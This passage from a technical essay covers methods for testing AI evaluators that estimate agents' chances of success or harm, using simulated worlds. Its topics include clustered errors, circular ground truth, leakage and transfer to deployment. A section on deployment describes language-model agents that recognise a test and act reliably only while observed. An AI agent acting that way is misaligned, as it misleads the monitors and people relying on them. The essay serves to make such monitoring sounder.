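| Gemini 3 Flash, high | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
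| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, medium | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, none | 6.0 | 5.7 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout, thinking | 2.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 14.9 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 11.3 |

A model that ignored the table and always acted on a probability of 0.5 would have a total regret of about 7.6%. Qwen did worse than that in both columns. Its reported probabilities were fairly good, but it mostly failed to apply the costs.

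Reasoning helped more with decisions than with probabilities. For GPT-5.5 with five features, it reduced the residual from 1.9% to 0.5% and left belief loss almost unchanged. In a follow-up, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probabilities without the table and asked only for the decision. It chose the action those probabilities implied every time with reasoning and 88% of the time without it. The small residual with reasoning therefore seems to come from the model forming slightly different beliefs in separate conversations, not from an inability to use the costs.

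The belief-loss figures probably understate the loss for a single report, because Sun and colleagues averaged the five reports for each target probability, which removes much of the noise.

The last column raises a more serious doubt about what belief loss means. The models were not given the rule that only the *number* of features matters. A model could instead look for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one and report how often those were positive. With five features, ten combinations have exactly two present. They share 50 rows, so each combination has about five. The frequency among five cases is a poor estimate of the true probability, but there is some reason to prefer exact matches when the rule is unknown.

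When Sun and colleagues measured regret against these exact-match frequencies, average total regret fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. Average belief loss also fell, by about half with three features and a quarter with five. GPT-5.5 with reasoning went from 2.1% total regret to almost none, so it had apparently been counting exact matches nearly perfectly. In the paper's appendix, belief loss rises in four of the 18 settings with five features (Llama, Qwen, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with little or no reasoning), although Sun and colleagues summarize the result as lower belief loss across the tested scenarios.

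Much of the measured belief loss therefore reflects a different guess about the rule. A perfect reasoner that didn't know the rule would probably combine exact matches with similar cases, so its answer would match neither standard. Every metric in this section has the same weakness, because it is only as meaningful as the probability it compares against.

Sun and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks with known probabilities. In one of them, the model read descriptions of the weather and decided whether to issue a hail warning. Training it only to report accurate probabilities reduced belief loss by 12.5 percentage points, but reduced total regret by only 2.4 points when it decided in a separate conversation. When it could see its own report while deciding, total regret fell by 11.1 points. Training only on decisions reduced total regret by 18.4 points and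 belief loss by 2.0. For a Llama model, training on probabilities increased total regret in the weather task. A good score on probabilities is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will make good decisions, and a tester should measure both if the evaluator has to do both.

### Confidence intervals when cases share a world

The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, assumes that the cases are independent, but cases from one simulated world usually aren't. If an evaluator is wrong about how treasuries grow in a game, its estimates for every question about treasuries in that game will be off in the same direction. Comparing estimates with known probabilities instead of outcomes removes the luck that outcomes in a world share, but not these shared errors. If the tester estimated the probabilities using the same random seeds for every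 case, the sampling errors in those probabilities may also be correlated.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which treat each group of related cases as a unit:

1. Compute the error measure e for each case, such as (q − p)², and its overall average ē. To compare two evaluators, let e be the difference between their errors on the same case.
2. Within each world, add up e − ē over all its cases.
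3. Square these sums, add them over all worlds, take the square root and divide by the total number of cases.

If all worlds have the same number of cases, clustering standard errors by world is nearly the same as taking one average per world and treating those averages as the data. The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one.

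As a rough guide for planning, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of cases in each world and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two cases from the same world. *ForecastBench-Sim* has 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 worlds, or about 423 per world. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 22, so the questions carry as much information as about 210 independent ones.

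With so few worlds, the clustered standard error is unreliable and tends to be too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 clusters as a standard minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, it puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that intervals based on this standard error fail in small tests with clustered questions, and recommends a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own average. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single cases. Resampling whole worlds accounts for smaller groups inside them, such as repeated reports on one case, but it doesn't solve the problem of too few worlds.

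None of this is necessary if the tester cares about only one world. The tester can draw the cases in the hand-off world at random from hand-off transcripts, and an ordinary interval then describes the evaluator's error in that world, but not in others. Similarly, the variation between the random samples that Dai and colleagues drew from each of their three worlds describes only that world. No model had the lowest divergence in all three, so the choice of world matters.

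Adding new worlds improves conclusions about worlds in general more than adding new cases from the same worlds. With a within-world correlation of 0.05, 800 cases spread over 40 worlds provide as much information as about 410 independent cases, nearly twice as much as the 4,655 questions from 11 worlds.

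## How do synthetic tests mislead?

A synthetic test can pass an evaluator that would fail elsewhere, usually because the evaluator and the simulator share a formula, an assumption or data. It can also fail an evaluator that reasoned correctly, because the tester withheld information it needed or miscalculated the true probabilities. These faults rarely show in the final score, but a tester can check for most of them with little effort, often before running any evaluator.

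### Circular truth

Suppose an evaluator converts a weighted sum of signals, v, into a probability with the formula sigmoid(2v), as Aiersilan and Savitt do in SWARM. If the designer of a simulated world uses the same formula to draw the outcomes, the evaluator's error is guaranteed to be zero in every case.

The table shows what happens to the same evaluator if the world follows sigmoid(4v) instead.

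| v | Report | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.168 | 0.039 | +0.129 |
| −0.4 | 0.310 | 0.168 | +0.142 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.690 | 0.832 | −0.142 |
| 0.8 | 0.832 | 0.961 | −0.129 |

The root-mean-square error over these five cases is 0.12. The evaluator still ranks them perfectly.

Circularity is harder to spot when it comes from the data. A designer might base simulated agents' success rates on logs of past runs. If those logs contain the evaluator's verdicts instead of test results, the simulator will reproduce the evaluator's judgments. The same happens if one language model labels the simulated interactions and then serves as the evaluator.

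To expose circularity in the formula, the tester changes the formula that generates the probabilities and leaves the evaluator unchanged. If the error rises from zero to exactly the difference between the two formulas, the original result didn't measure the evaluator's ability to interpret evidence. An evaluator that learns from examples should get new ones from the changed simulator, and its estimates should then follow the new probabilities. To find circularity through data, the tester has to trace the source of each number in the simulator.

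### Shared assumptions

Copying a whole formula is probably rare. More often, the evaluator and the simulator share an assumption, and the test can't show whether that assumption is true.

Suppose transcripts in the hand-off world can contain two warning signs, each appearing with probability 0.1 for reliable agents and 0.6 for unreliable ones. The simulator draws the signs independently given the agent's type, and the evaluator also treats them as independent. When both signs are present, the reliable type has weight 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.007 and the unreliable type has weight 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108, so the agent is reliable with probability 0.061 and succeeds with probability 0.43. The evaluator also reports 0.43, so the test finds no error.

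In real transcripts, a single false claim about a file might trigger both signs. If the second sign always appears when the first does, it adds no information, and the correct probability is still 0.54. The evaluator's estimate would be 0.11 too low on every such transcript, and testing it on more cases from the original simulator would not reveal the error.

Researchers who reconstruct hidden objects from indirect measurements call this an *inverse crime*. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who applied it to tests where the same model generates and interprets the synthetic data. They considered such tests trivial and wanted the program that generates the data to have "no connection" to the one that interprets them.

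In one of Wirgin's examples, a quantity φ produces the measurement a₁φ + a₂φ², but the method under test assumes the measurement is a₁φ, so it returns φ + (a₂/a₁)φ². If a₂/a₁ is 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, the method returns 0.48, which is 20% too high. If the tester also generates the data without the squared term, the method returns exactly 0.4, and the test doesn't reveal the error.

Wirgin nevertheless defends same-model tests, because they can show when the evidence doesn't determine the answer. In his example, a wave reflects off a mirror at position φ. At a single frequency, every position φ + nπ/k fits the measurement equally well, where n is any integer and k depends on the frequency. With k = 10 and the mirror at 0.4, positions of about 0.09 and 0.71 give the same reading. Measurements at other frequencies can rule out these false positions. A tester can use a simulator in the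 same way. If an evaluator given the exact rules still can't distinguish two kinds of agent, the transcripts lack the necessary evidence, and a better evaluator won't help.

A same-model test is also a good way to find bugs. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging electrical conductivity, recommends it as a first check. The next step is to generate data with an independent model, or at least with a much finer grid that doesn't just subdivide the method's own. According to *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020), changing the grid isn't enough, and the noise and the way the simulated surface scatters light should also differ from the method's assumptions. For an evaluator, this could mean simulating agents whose mistakes come in clusters, or warning signs that overlap.

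Weather and ocean forecasters face the same problem when they test how well a system combines a model with observations. They run a simulation, treat it as the truth and take artificial observations from it. They then feed these into a second simulation that starts from a different state, and measure how close it comes to the first. *Application of Continuous Data Assimilation in High-Resolution Ocean Modeling* (2023) calls the two simulations *identical twins* if they use the same model and physics, and *fraternal twins* if the physics differ.

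*Evaluation of nonidentical versus identical twin approaches for observation impact assessments* (Yu, Fennel and colleagues, 2019) compared identical twin tests of the Gulf of Mexico, in which the same model produces the truth and the forecast, with tests that use two different models. The identical twin tests overestimated the value of satellite observations and underestimated that of temperature and salinity profiles. A shared model can therefore distort estimates of how useful each kind of evidence is, as well as how good the system is. A team that relied on such a test to decide what to show its evaluator might choose the wrong evidence. Yu and colleagues say that the truth and the forecast should ideally come from different models.

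The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In a discussion among forecasters on *Identical Twin NR*, a page from the US weather agency NOAA, Ad Stoffelen argued that identical-twin experiments may *underestimate* the value of a new observing system, because a perfect model needs only a few observations to get close to the truth and more add little. A tester therefore can't correct for a shared model by subtracting a fixed amount.

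A tester can run both kinds of test. Errico's experiments at NASA used an identical-twin setup alongside a full one to compare forecasts with and without model error. For an evaluator, the test that matches its assumptions measures calculation errors, and any additional error in the other test comes from the assumptions. The evaluator with two warning signs has no error in the matching test but is wrong by 0.11 in the other whenever both signs appear.

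Even the ranking of evaluators may depend on the model they share, since the Gulf of Mexico results suggest that comparisons can change when the whole model does. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) argues that networks trained and tested on data from one process are all affected equally. Their ranking did hold when the researchers changed the width of a blurring filter in the test data, but changing one parameter is a mild test.

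### When every true probability is 0 or 1

Sinaga and Nair (2025), in *Calibration Meets Reality*, studied methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities after training. They included a synthetic dataset so that they could assess calibration against known probabilities. It has 1,000 cases with ten features each, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome is positive if the first two features add up to more than 1, so every known probability is either 0 or 1.

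If every true probability in a synthetic dataset is 0 or 1, knowing the probabilities adds nothing to knowing the outcomes. Such a dataset also rewards extreme reports. An evaluator that reports 0.99 for positive cases and 0.01 for negative ones scores better than one that reports 0.9 and 0.1.

| True probabilities | Squared error, reports of 0.9 and 0.1 | Squared error, reports of 0.99 and 0.01 |
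|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0361 |

The second evaluator looks far better on the first kind of case, though it would be badly overconfident on the second.

Sinaga and Nair's largest improvement was for logistic regression trained on only the two relevant features. Isotonic regression, which replaces the classifier's scores with a rising step function fitted to outcomes, reduced its expected calibration error from 0.146 to 0.009 and its Brier score from 0.046 to 0.004. Sinaga and Nair attribute the original error to the limited sample. A more likely explanation is that their logistic regression penalizes large coefficients, which makes its probabilities change gradually where the true probability jumps from 0 to 1. Isotonic regression made the change steeper. This improved the estimates on this dataset, but it doesn't show whether the method can distinguish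 a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.8.

A designer can create this problem by accident. Dai and colleagues built peer-review and credit-risk worlds where, in the Low setting, every true probability would be 0 or 1 without the hidden random adjustment. The Low setting of their covert-transfer world has only two true probabilities, 0 and 0.963.

A test is just as uninformative when its known probabilities are all close together. If they are spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.55, an evaluator that always answers 0.525 has a root-mean-square error of only 0.014 without reading anything.

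Before testing an evaluator, the tester should count how many true probabilities fall in each tenth of the scale. It also helps to score two dummy evaluators, one that always reports the average probability and one that rounds the true probability to 0 or 1. If either does nearly as well as a perfect evaluator, the cases make the test too easy to pass. In the hand-off world, the averaging evaluator has a mean squared error of 0.0147 and the rounding evaluator has one of 0.077. Both probabilities in that world are above one half, so it can't be used to test how an evaluator handles unlikely events.

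A tester can fill such gaps by generating many cases and keeping those with the probabilities needed. This doesn't change the right answers, because each probability depends only on the visible evidence, but selecting cases by their outcomes does. If a tester selects runs for a hand-off test so that half are successes, the success rate falls from 0.54 to 0.28 with the sign and from 0.82 to 0.60 without it, so the original probabilities are no longer correct.

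### Evidence that changes on the way to the evaluator

Even if a memo contains exactly the evidence the designer intended, its file name and other metadata often come from different software.

Suppose software adds "retry" to the file names of half of all failed runs. Among transcripts with the warning sign, 23% then contain the word, and all of those runs failed. The others succeed with probability 0.54/0.77, or 0.70. An evaluator that notices the pattern will correctly report 0 for the marked runs and 0.70 for the rest. Compared with 0.54, these reports have a mean squared error of 0.087, about twice that of the constant evaluator on the same transcripts. Yet their expected Brier score is 0.161, well below 0.248, which should be the lowest possible. If an evaluator's reports are far from the computed probabilities but predict outcomes better than those probabilities do, information about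 the outcomes has probably leaked into the transcripts.

The tester can look for leaks without running an evaluator. Nothing the evaluator sees should help predict y − p, the difference between a case's outcome and its true probability. The tester trains a simple model to predict this difference from the file name, text length and case order. If the model does better than chance on new cases, the evidence contains a leak.

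Even the order of cases can matter. If someone sorted the cases by outcome, a case's position would reveal the answer.

A language model that rewrites transcripts can leak facts from its prompt, such as the agent's type, or drop facts that the evaluator needs. The check on y − p doesn't detect dropped facts. If a sign disappears from a transcript, the run's computed probability is still 0.54, and runs with that probability still succeed 54% of the time.

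To find lost facts, a second program or a person has to extract the facts from the text and compare them with the originals, but either may also make mistakes.

### Base rates that nobody disclosed

An evaluator can reason perfectly and still be wrong if it doesn't know how common each kind of agent is. Suppose it knows everything about the hand-off world except that 70% of agents are reliable, and assumes that half are. When the sign is present, the weights of the two types are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the agent is reliable with probability 1/7. The evaluator reports

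1/7 × 0.9 + 6/7 × 0.4 = 0.471

instead of 0.54. Without the sign it reports 0.746 instead of 0.82. Its mean squared error is 0.0053, about ten times that of the slightly-off evaluator from earlier, which makes small errors in both cases.

If the evaluator had no way to learn the rate, the test is at fault. Such a test may even reward unrealistic beliefs. In the covert-transfer world, half of the workers hide the tag. An evaluator that expected only one worker in a hundred to leak secrets, which might be sensible elsewhere, would report 0.03 for the memo whose correct answer is 0.765.

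A few examples don't solve the problem, because an estimate of the peer-review world's acceptance rate from 25 sample memos has a standard error of about 0.09.

As with other missing rules, the simplest check is to state the base rate and rerun the test. The pattern of errors can also help identify the cause. In covert transfer, an evaluator that assumes one leaker in a hundred divides the odds of every possible leak by 99, so its log-odds are always too low by the same amount. A constant shift like this suggests a wrong base rate, while an evaluator that misreads the evidence usually makes errors that vary between cases. The pattern is less clear in the hand-off world, where the base rate concerns the agent's type and the evaluator reports the probability of success.

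### Errors in the computed truth

A bug in the calculation can make every correct report look wrong. To find such bugs, the tester runs the simulator many times, ideally with new seeds, and compares the outcomes with the computed probabilities. For any group of runs, the test statistic is

z = Σ(y − p) / √(Σ p(1 − p)),

which should usually lie between −2 and 2 if the probabilities are right.

Checking only the overall total can miss errors. Suppose the designer forgets to apply Bayes' rule and computes 0.75 for every hand-off transcript. In 1,000 runs that match the rules exactly, the predicted and actual numbers of successes are both 750, so z is zero. The error appears when the tester separates the runs by whether they show the sign.

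| Runs | Number | Predicted successes | Actual successes | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 750 | 0 |
| Sign | 250 | 187.5 | 135 | −7.7 |
| No sign | 750 | 562.5 | 615 | +4.4 |

Useful groups include ranges of the computed probability, each visible fact, and pairs of facts. With 50 groups, two or three values of z will fall outside ±1.96 by chance, so a stricter limit such as ±3.5 makes sense. Small errors take many runs to detect, about 4,900 in the affected group for an error of 0.02 near a probability of one half. That many runs is practical if the simulator doesn't use a language model.

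This check misses mistakes that the simulator and the calculation share. In the peer-review world, where the threshold is 11.5, a paper with a score of exactly 12.5 is accepted even if the hidden adjustment is −1, so its probability of acceptance is 0.95. But computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, and a program might add up the points to 12.499999. The paper would then be rejected whenever the adjustment was −1, lowering its probability of acceptance to 0.86. If the simulator and the calculation use the same faulty code, the simulated outcomes will agree with 0.86, although the written rules imply 0.95.

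Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by storing scores as whole numbers of tenths. More generally, a second person can code the calculation from the written rules without looking at the first program. Working out a few cases by hand also helps.

*Simulation-based calibration* is a check for programs that estimate hidden quantities by sampling, as a designer may need when there are too many hidden states to list. It works as follows:

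1. Draw a hidden quantity, such as an agent's skill, from its starting distribution.
2. Simulate evidence from it.
3. Give only the evidence to the program, and have it draw 19 independent samples of the hidden quantity.
4. Count how many samples are below the true value.
5. Repeat all of this many times.

If the program is correct, the true value and the 19 samples come from the same distribution, so the number of samples below the true value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19. Too many counts at both ends mean the program is overconfident, because the true value often lies outside all its samples. Too many in the middle mean its estimates are too spread out, and more on one side than the other mean they are biased.

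For example, let an agent's skill be its chance of completing a subtask, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. If the agent completes seven of ten subtasks, its chance of completing the next one is 8/12, or 0.667. A bug that includes each subtask twice changes this to 15/22, or 0.682. Detecting the error by comparing outcomes with that probability would take about 7,600 such agents. Even among agents that completed all ten subtasks, where the error is larger, it would take over 400. But the bug also makes the program too certain of the agent's skill, so about 20% of the counts would be 0 or 19, instead of 10%. Around 100 repetitions would usually be enough to notice this.

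The method doesn't catch every error. A program that ignores the evidence and samples from the starting distribution passes, much as the constant evaluator is perfectly calibrated. Comparing outcomes within groups exposes the problem, since agents that completed seven subtasks succeed at the next one two thirds of the time, not the half that the program would predict. Checking each hidden quantity separately can also miss errors in how the program relates them. A program might estimate skill and task difficulty well separately but fail to recognize that an agent with poor results on a hard task may still be skilled. And because the simulator supplies both the hidden values and the evidence, the method can't show that the simulator's rules are the intended ones.

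### Tuning on the test generator

A team that improves an evaluator by repeatedly testing it on one simulator will gradually fit the evaluator to that simulator. New cases don't prevent this if they follow the same rules.

In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the test memos present new cases but follow the same rules as the training memos. In the High setting of peer review, 50 training memos are expected to cover only 3.8% of the combinations of visible facts, weighted by how often they occur. In credit risk, the figure is 1.0%. A model therefore can't do well on the test memos just by remembering the training memos, but it can reuse the rules and phrases it has learned. This design suits testing whether a model can learn a particular world, but it doesn't show how well the model would judge a world with other rules.

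Suppose a team has tuned an evaluator on the hand-off world until it reports 0.54 when the sign is present and 0.82 when it is absent. In a second world, the sign appears with probability 0.3 for reliable agents and 0.4 for unreliable ones, and everything else is the same. The sign is now only weak evidence of unreliability, so the correct probabilities are 0.72 and 0.77. The tuned evaluator's estimate is 0.18 too low when the sign is present, although it would pass a test on any number of new cases from the first world.

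| What is new in the test | What the evaluator can reuse from tuning |
|---|---|
| Only the cases | The rules, probabilities and wording |
| The wording | The rules and probabilities |
| The probabilities | The form of the rules and the wording |
| The rules, such as signs that overlap | The wording and some general reasoning |
| A whole world by another designer | General reasoning |

Researchers on inverse problems disagree about how much has to change. *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) describes a method that learns from examples, and takes its training and test data from the same model. It argues that this is not an inverse crime, because the method never uses the model directly and because in practice the same device might produce both sets of data. The second argument works for an instrument that stays the same, but an evaluator of AI agents will usually have to judge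 agents that no simulator produced.

For one imaging problem, *AdjointFlow* (2026) uses training data from an eighth-order numerical scheme and test data from fourth- and sixth-order schemes. This shows whether the method depends on the details of the numerical calculation, though the physics stays the same. An equivalent test for an evaluator would change the wording or the probabilities but keep the rules the same.

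A team can check whether an evaluator has been tuned to its test worlds by withholding several other worlds from everyone who works on it, then comparing its error on the two sets. The evaluator still needs to be given the rules or some examples from each withheld world, or the test will again measure the effect of not knowing the base rates. The two sets should be about equally difficult, which the team can check by running an evaluator that nobody has tuned on either.

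The new worlds also lose their value if the team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and the measured error of each has an independent standard error of 0.002. The best-looking version will, on average, seem about 0.0037 better than it is. The team then needs another unused world to measure the chosen version's error.

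## Do results in simulation carry over to real agents?

A low error in simulation may lead a team to believe three different things about its evaluator, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The evaluator reasons well in the test world | Its error against the known probabilities of that world |
| The best evaluator there is also the best elsewhere | Scores for many evaluators in both settings |
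| Its error in deployment will be as small | Outcomes from deployed agents |

There is some evidence that rankings of evaluators carry over from simulation to real agents, but very little that their errors stay the same size. This matters for a guardrail because ten evaluators could rank exactly as they did in simulation while all estimating the probability of harm 0.2 too low in deployment, which would make all of them unsafe to use.

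Even checking whether evaluators rank in the same order in simulation as they do with real agents is hard, because each evaluator contributes only one data point. With ten evaluators, an observed correlation of 0.8 between the two settings has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95.

### Rankings in a simulated world and on real leaderboards

*CivWorldBench*, released in October 2026, offers the most detailed evidence on rankings. It tested eleven language models at 1,900 points across 475 worlds in the strategy game Freeciv, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested at only 190 of these points to save money. The models had to forecast events and quantities, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilization was, and predict how an edit to the game would change its course.

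The designers measured the effects of edits by comparing the edited, placebo and unedited branches described earlier. They also ran eight continuations with new seeds at each of 92 points, to estimate how well someone who knew the full state but not the future random draws could forecast. The original continuations looked typical of these sets, with an average rank of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, reloading changed how often some events occurred, because the game's computer players reconsider their form of government after a reload.

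Most of the questions about events state how often such events happen, and a model that repeats that figure gets an improvement of zero. Kimi K3 did best, improving the Brier score by 0.025, while gpt-oss-120b made it worse by 0.031. The reruns suggest that an improvement of 0.108 is possible with full information.

The models did worse on edits. Most predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but in the main setting all eleven would have had smaller errors if they had predicted no effect. They also tended to change their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real edit. Missing knowledge explains part of this. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a game manual and calculation tools, its overall index rose from 28 to 51, where 100 is the estimated ceiling.

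Rankings sometimes changed even within this one game. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked eighth of eleven at estimating the size of effects in the main set of worlds, but second in a set with different rules, maps and difficulty levels. Some of that difference may be chance, since the model answered at so few points.

The designers then compared their index with real-world forecasting leaderboards, after adding four models to increase the overlap. The intervals in the table use a standard approximation, which is crude for so few models.

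| Leaderboard | Models in common | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament | 4 | 0.86–0.88 | −0.56 to 1.00 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 to 1.00 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 to 1.00 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.98 |

Pooling the four gives a correlation of 0.73 across ten different models. Randomly shuffling the index scores among the models produces a correlation that strong less than 1% of the time, so the association is probably real. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, which covers 30 models, the rank correlation was only 0.43.

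The designers argue that their index measures forecasting skill in particular, because it correlates more strongly with these leaderboards than with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (0.76 across eleven models), which measures general ability. But among models with scores on both indices, the general index correlated more strongly than theirs with three of the four leaderboards (0.99 against 0.87, 0.96 against 0.92 and 0.99 against 0.95). It did worse on the fourth, Prophet Arena (−0.65 against 0.51), where only three models had both scores. So far, a team could have picked a forecaster about as well from a general ranking.

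All four leaderboards cover world events, so they don't show which model would best judge an agent's transcript. Better forecasters also didn't always give better advice. Kimi K3 forecast better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but compared with revising its plans alone, an agent scored 1.4 points higher with Sol's advice and 0.7 points lower with Kimi's. This is weak evidence because there were only four advisers.

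### Training in one world and testing in another

If probabilistic reasoning is a general skill, a model that learns it in a synthetic world should be able to use it elsewhere. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 624 kinds of simulated airline customer, each with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer wanted. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly chose the flight the customer wanted 81% of the time.

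The researchers trained three language models to imitate this program, including its wrong guesses. They then tested the models on a similar hotel task and on real products in a simulated web shop. The table shows accuracy after the last round, with and without this training.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% → 76% | 38% → 75% | 37% → 68% |
| Hotels | 37% → 66% | 41% → 65% | 36% → 59% |
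| Web shop | 54% → 73% | 59% → 70% | 43% → 69% |

The skill carried over, though Gemma's gain fell from 39 points on flights to 29 on hotels and 19 in the web shop. Training on the customers' true choices instead of the program's guesses also helped, but less in every case.

The ranking of the systems changed when 500 people replaced the simulated customers. On average, no system can beat the Bayesian program in the simulated world, but with human customers the program did worse than the models that had learned to imitate it. The program's calculations relied on people choosing according to their preferences, and often they didn't. The untrained models, which had been close to chance in simulation, did well from the first round because most people want cheap flights. The trained models beat the untrained ones in only some of the three model families.

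These experiments count correct choices, but a model can choose well even when its probabilities are inaccurate. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that on the flight task, Gemma agreed with the program's choice 84% of the time after training on the program's guesses and 69% after training on true choices. Both versions put more probability on their top choice than the program did. That doesn't prove they were overconfident, because the program's choice probabilities come from a formula that favors better flights, not from how often customers pick each one. It is therefore still unclear whether accurate probabilities transfer along with accurate choices.

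### Why the error can grow in deployment

An evaluator that is perfect in the hand-off world can still be wrong about real agents for several reasons besides the assumptions it shares with the simulator.

The simplest difference is in the base rate. If 90% of deployed agents are reliable instead of 70%, the correct probabilities of success rise from 0.54 to 0.70 with the warning sign and from 0.82 to 0.88 without it. An evaluator that has learned the lower probabilities will be too pessimistic, especially about agents that show the sign.

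Real transcripts also contain more evidence than simulated ones. Suppose that half of the deployed agents that show the sign leave a log of passing tests, and that those with the log succeed with probability 0.90 and those without it with probability 0.18. The average is still 0.54, so an evaluator that ignores the log and estimates 0.54 for every agent showing the sign remains perfectly calibrated. But each of these estimates is now off by 0.36, whereas the error in simulation was zero.

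The hardest problem is that an agent may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. A rule-based agent can't do this, but one built on a language model might. Suppose half of the unreliable agents recognize the simulation and act exactly like reliable ones while in it. Then 85% of the agents in the test appear reliable, and the probabilities change as follows.

| | In the test | In deployment |
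|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with the sign | 17.5% | 25% |
| Success with the sign | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Success without the sign | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The tester's ground truth of 0.64 is correct for the test, and repeated runs will confirm it because they also take place in the test. But an evaluator that reports 0.64 will be 0.10 too optimistic about deployed agents.

A tester can compare how often the sign appears in test and deployment transcripts without knowing any outcomes. In the first row of the table, the sign is more common in deployment, and about 460 transcripts from each setting are usually enough to detect that difference. A different mix of agents would have a similar effect, so a tester who finds a difference still has to work out its cause. Even if the two sets of transcripts look the same, the agents may differ in ways that the transcripts don't show.

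### What real data can show

For some questions, a tester can estimate a real probability by asking many people. CIFAR-10H, a dataset from 2019, has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI, from 2020, has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 labels, the estimated probability of an answer has a standard error of at most 0.05. The tester can subtract this noise, as they would with repeated runs.

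This is the probability that a random person gives the answer, not that the answer is true. It suits an evaluator that predicts whether users will approve of an interaction. It doesn't help one that predicts task success, because 100 people who read one transcript still see only one run.

Replaying past events is closer to what a monitor does. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time to agents whose training data ended earlier. The agents could search for articles dated up to the simulated day, in an archive that eventually held 7.36 million, and could revise their forecasts on 330 questions at any time. The score was a version of the Brier score that gives 1 for a confident correct answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for a confident wrong answer.

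GPT 5.5 did best, but its top answer was right only 25% of the time, and it gave 27% of its wrong final answers a probability of at least 0.5. The open-weight models scored below zero with their standard software, so they would have done better by making no forecasts. They finished above zero with software that Goel and colleagues designed for the task. An evaluator's probabilities can depend on the software around the model, so a team should test the evaluator with the same software it will use in deployment.

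A replay can't show whether a single forecast was right, because each question has only one outcome. In *FutureSim*, a language model also decides whether an answer matches what happened, which can add errors. But replays would work well for testing evaluators of agents. A team can replay its logs of real runs, ask the evaluator for a probability at fixed points and reveal the outcome later.

In live use, acting on the evaluator's estimates can prevent a team from seeing the outcomes it needs to check them. If the team hands every task with an estimate below 0.6 to a human, it will never learn how often agents with the warning sign would have succeeded, so it can't check the estimate of 0.54. If failure would do little harm, the team can leave a random tenth of these tasks with the agent and give each of their outcomes ten times the weight. If the agent might do serious harm, the team has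 to let it continue in an isolated copy of the environment instead, where it may again recognize that it is being tested.

### Outcomes from an imperfect judge

Teams often use a language model to decide whether an agent succeeded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its mistakes distort the success rate. In their example, the judge accepts 90% of true successes (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 70% of true failures (its *specificity*). If θ is the true success rate, the judge reports successes at a rate of

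0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

To recover the true rate, the tester subtracts 0.3 and divides by 0.6. In general,

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the hand-off world, this judge would report the following rates.

| Runs | True success rate | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.750 |
| With the sign | 0.54 | 0.624 |
| Without the sign | 0.82 | 0.792 |

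The judge's overall rate is exactly right because its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel at 0.75, so a tester who checked only that rate would miss them. Measured against the judge's labels, a perfect evaluator's estimates seem 0.084 too low with the sign and 0.028 too high without it. An evaluator tuned to these labels would learn never to report a probability below 0.3, even for tasks that always fail.

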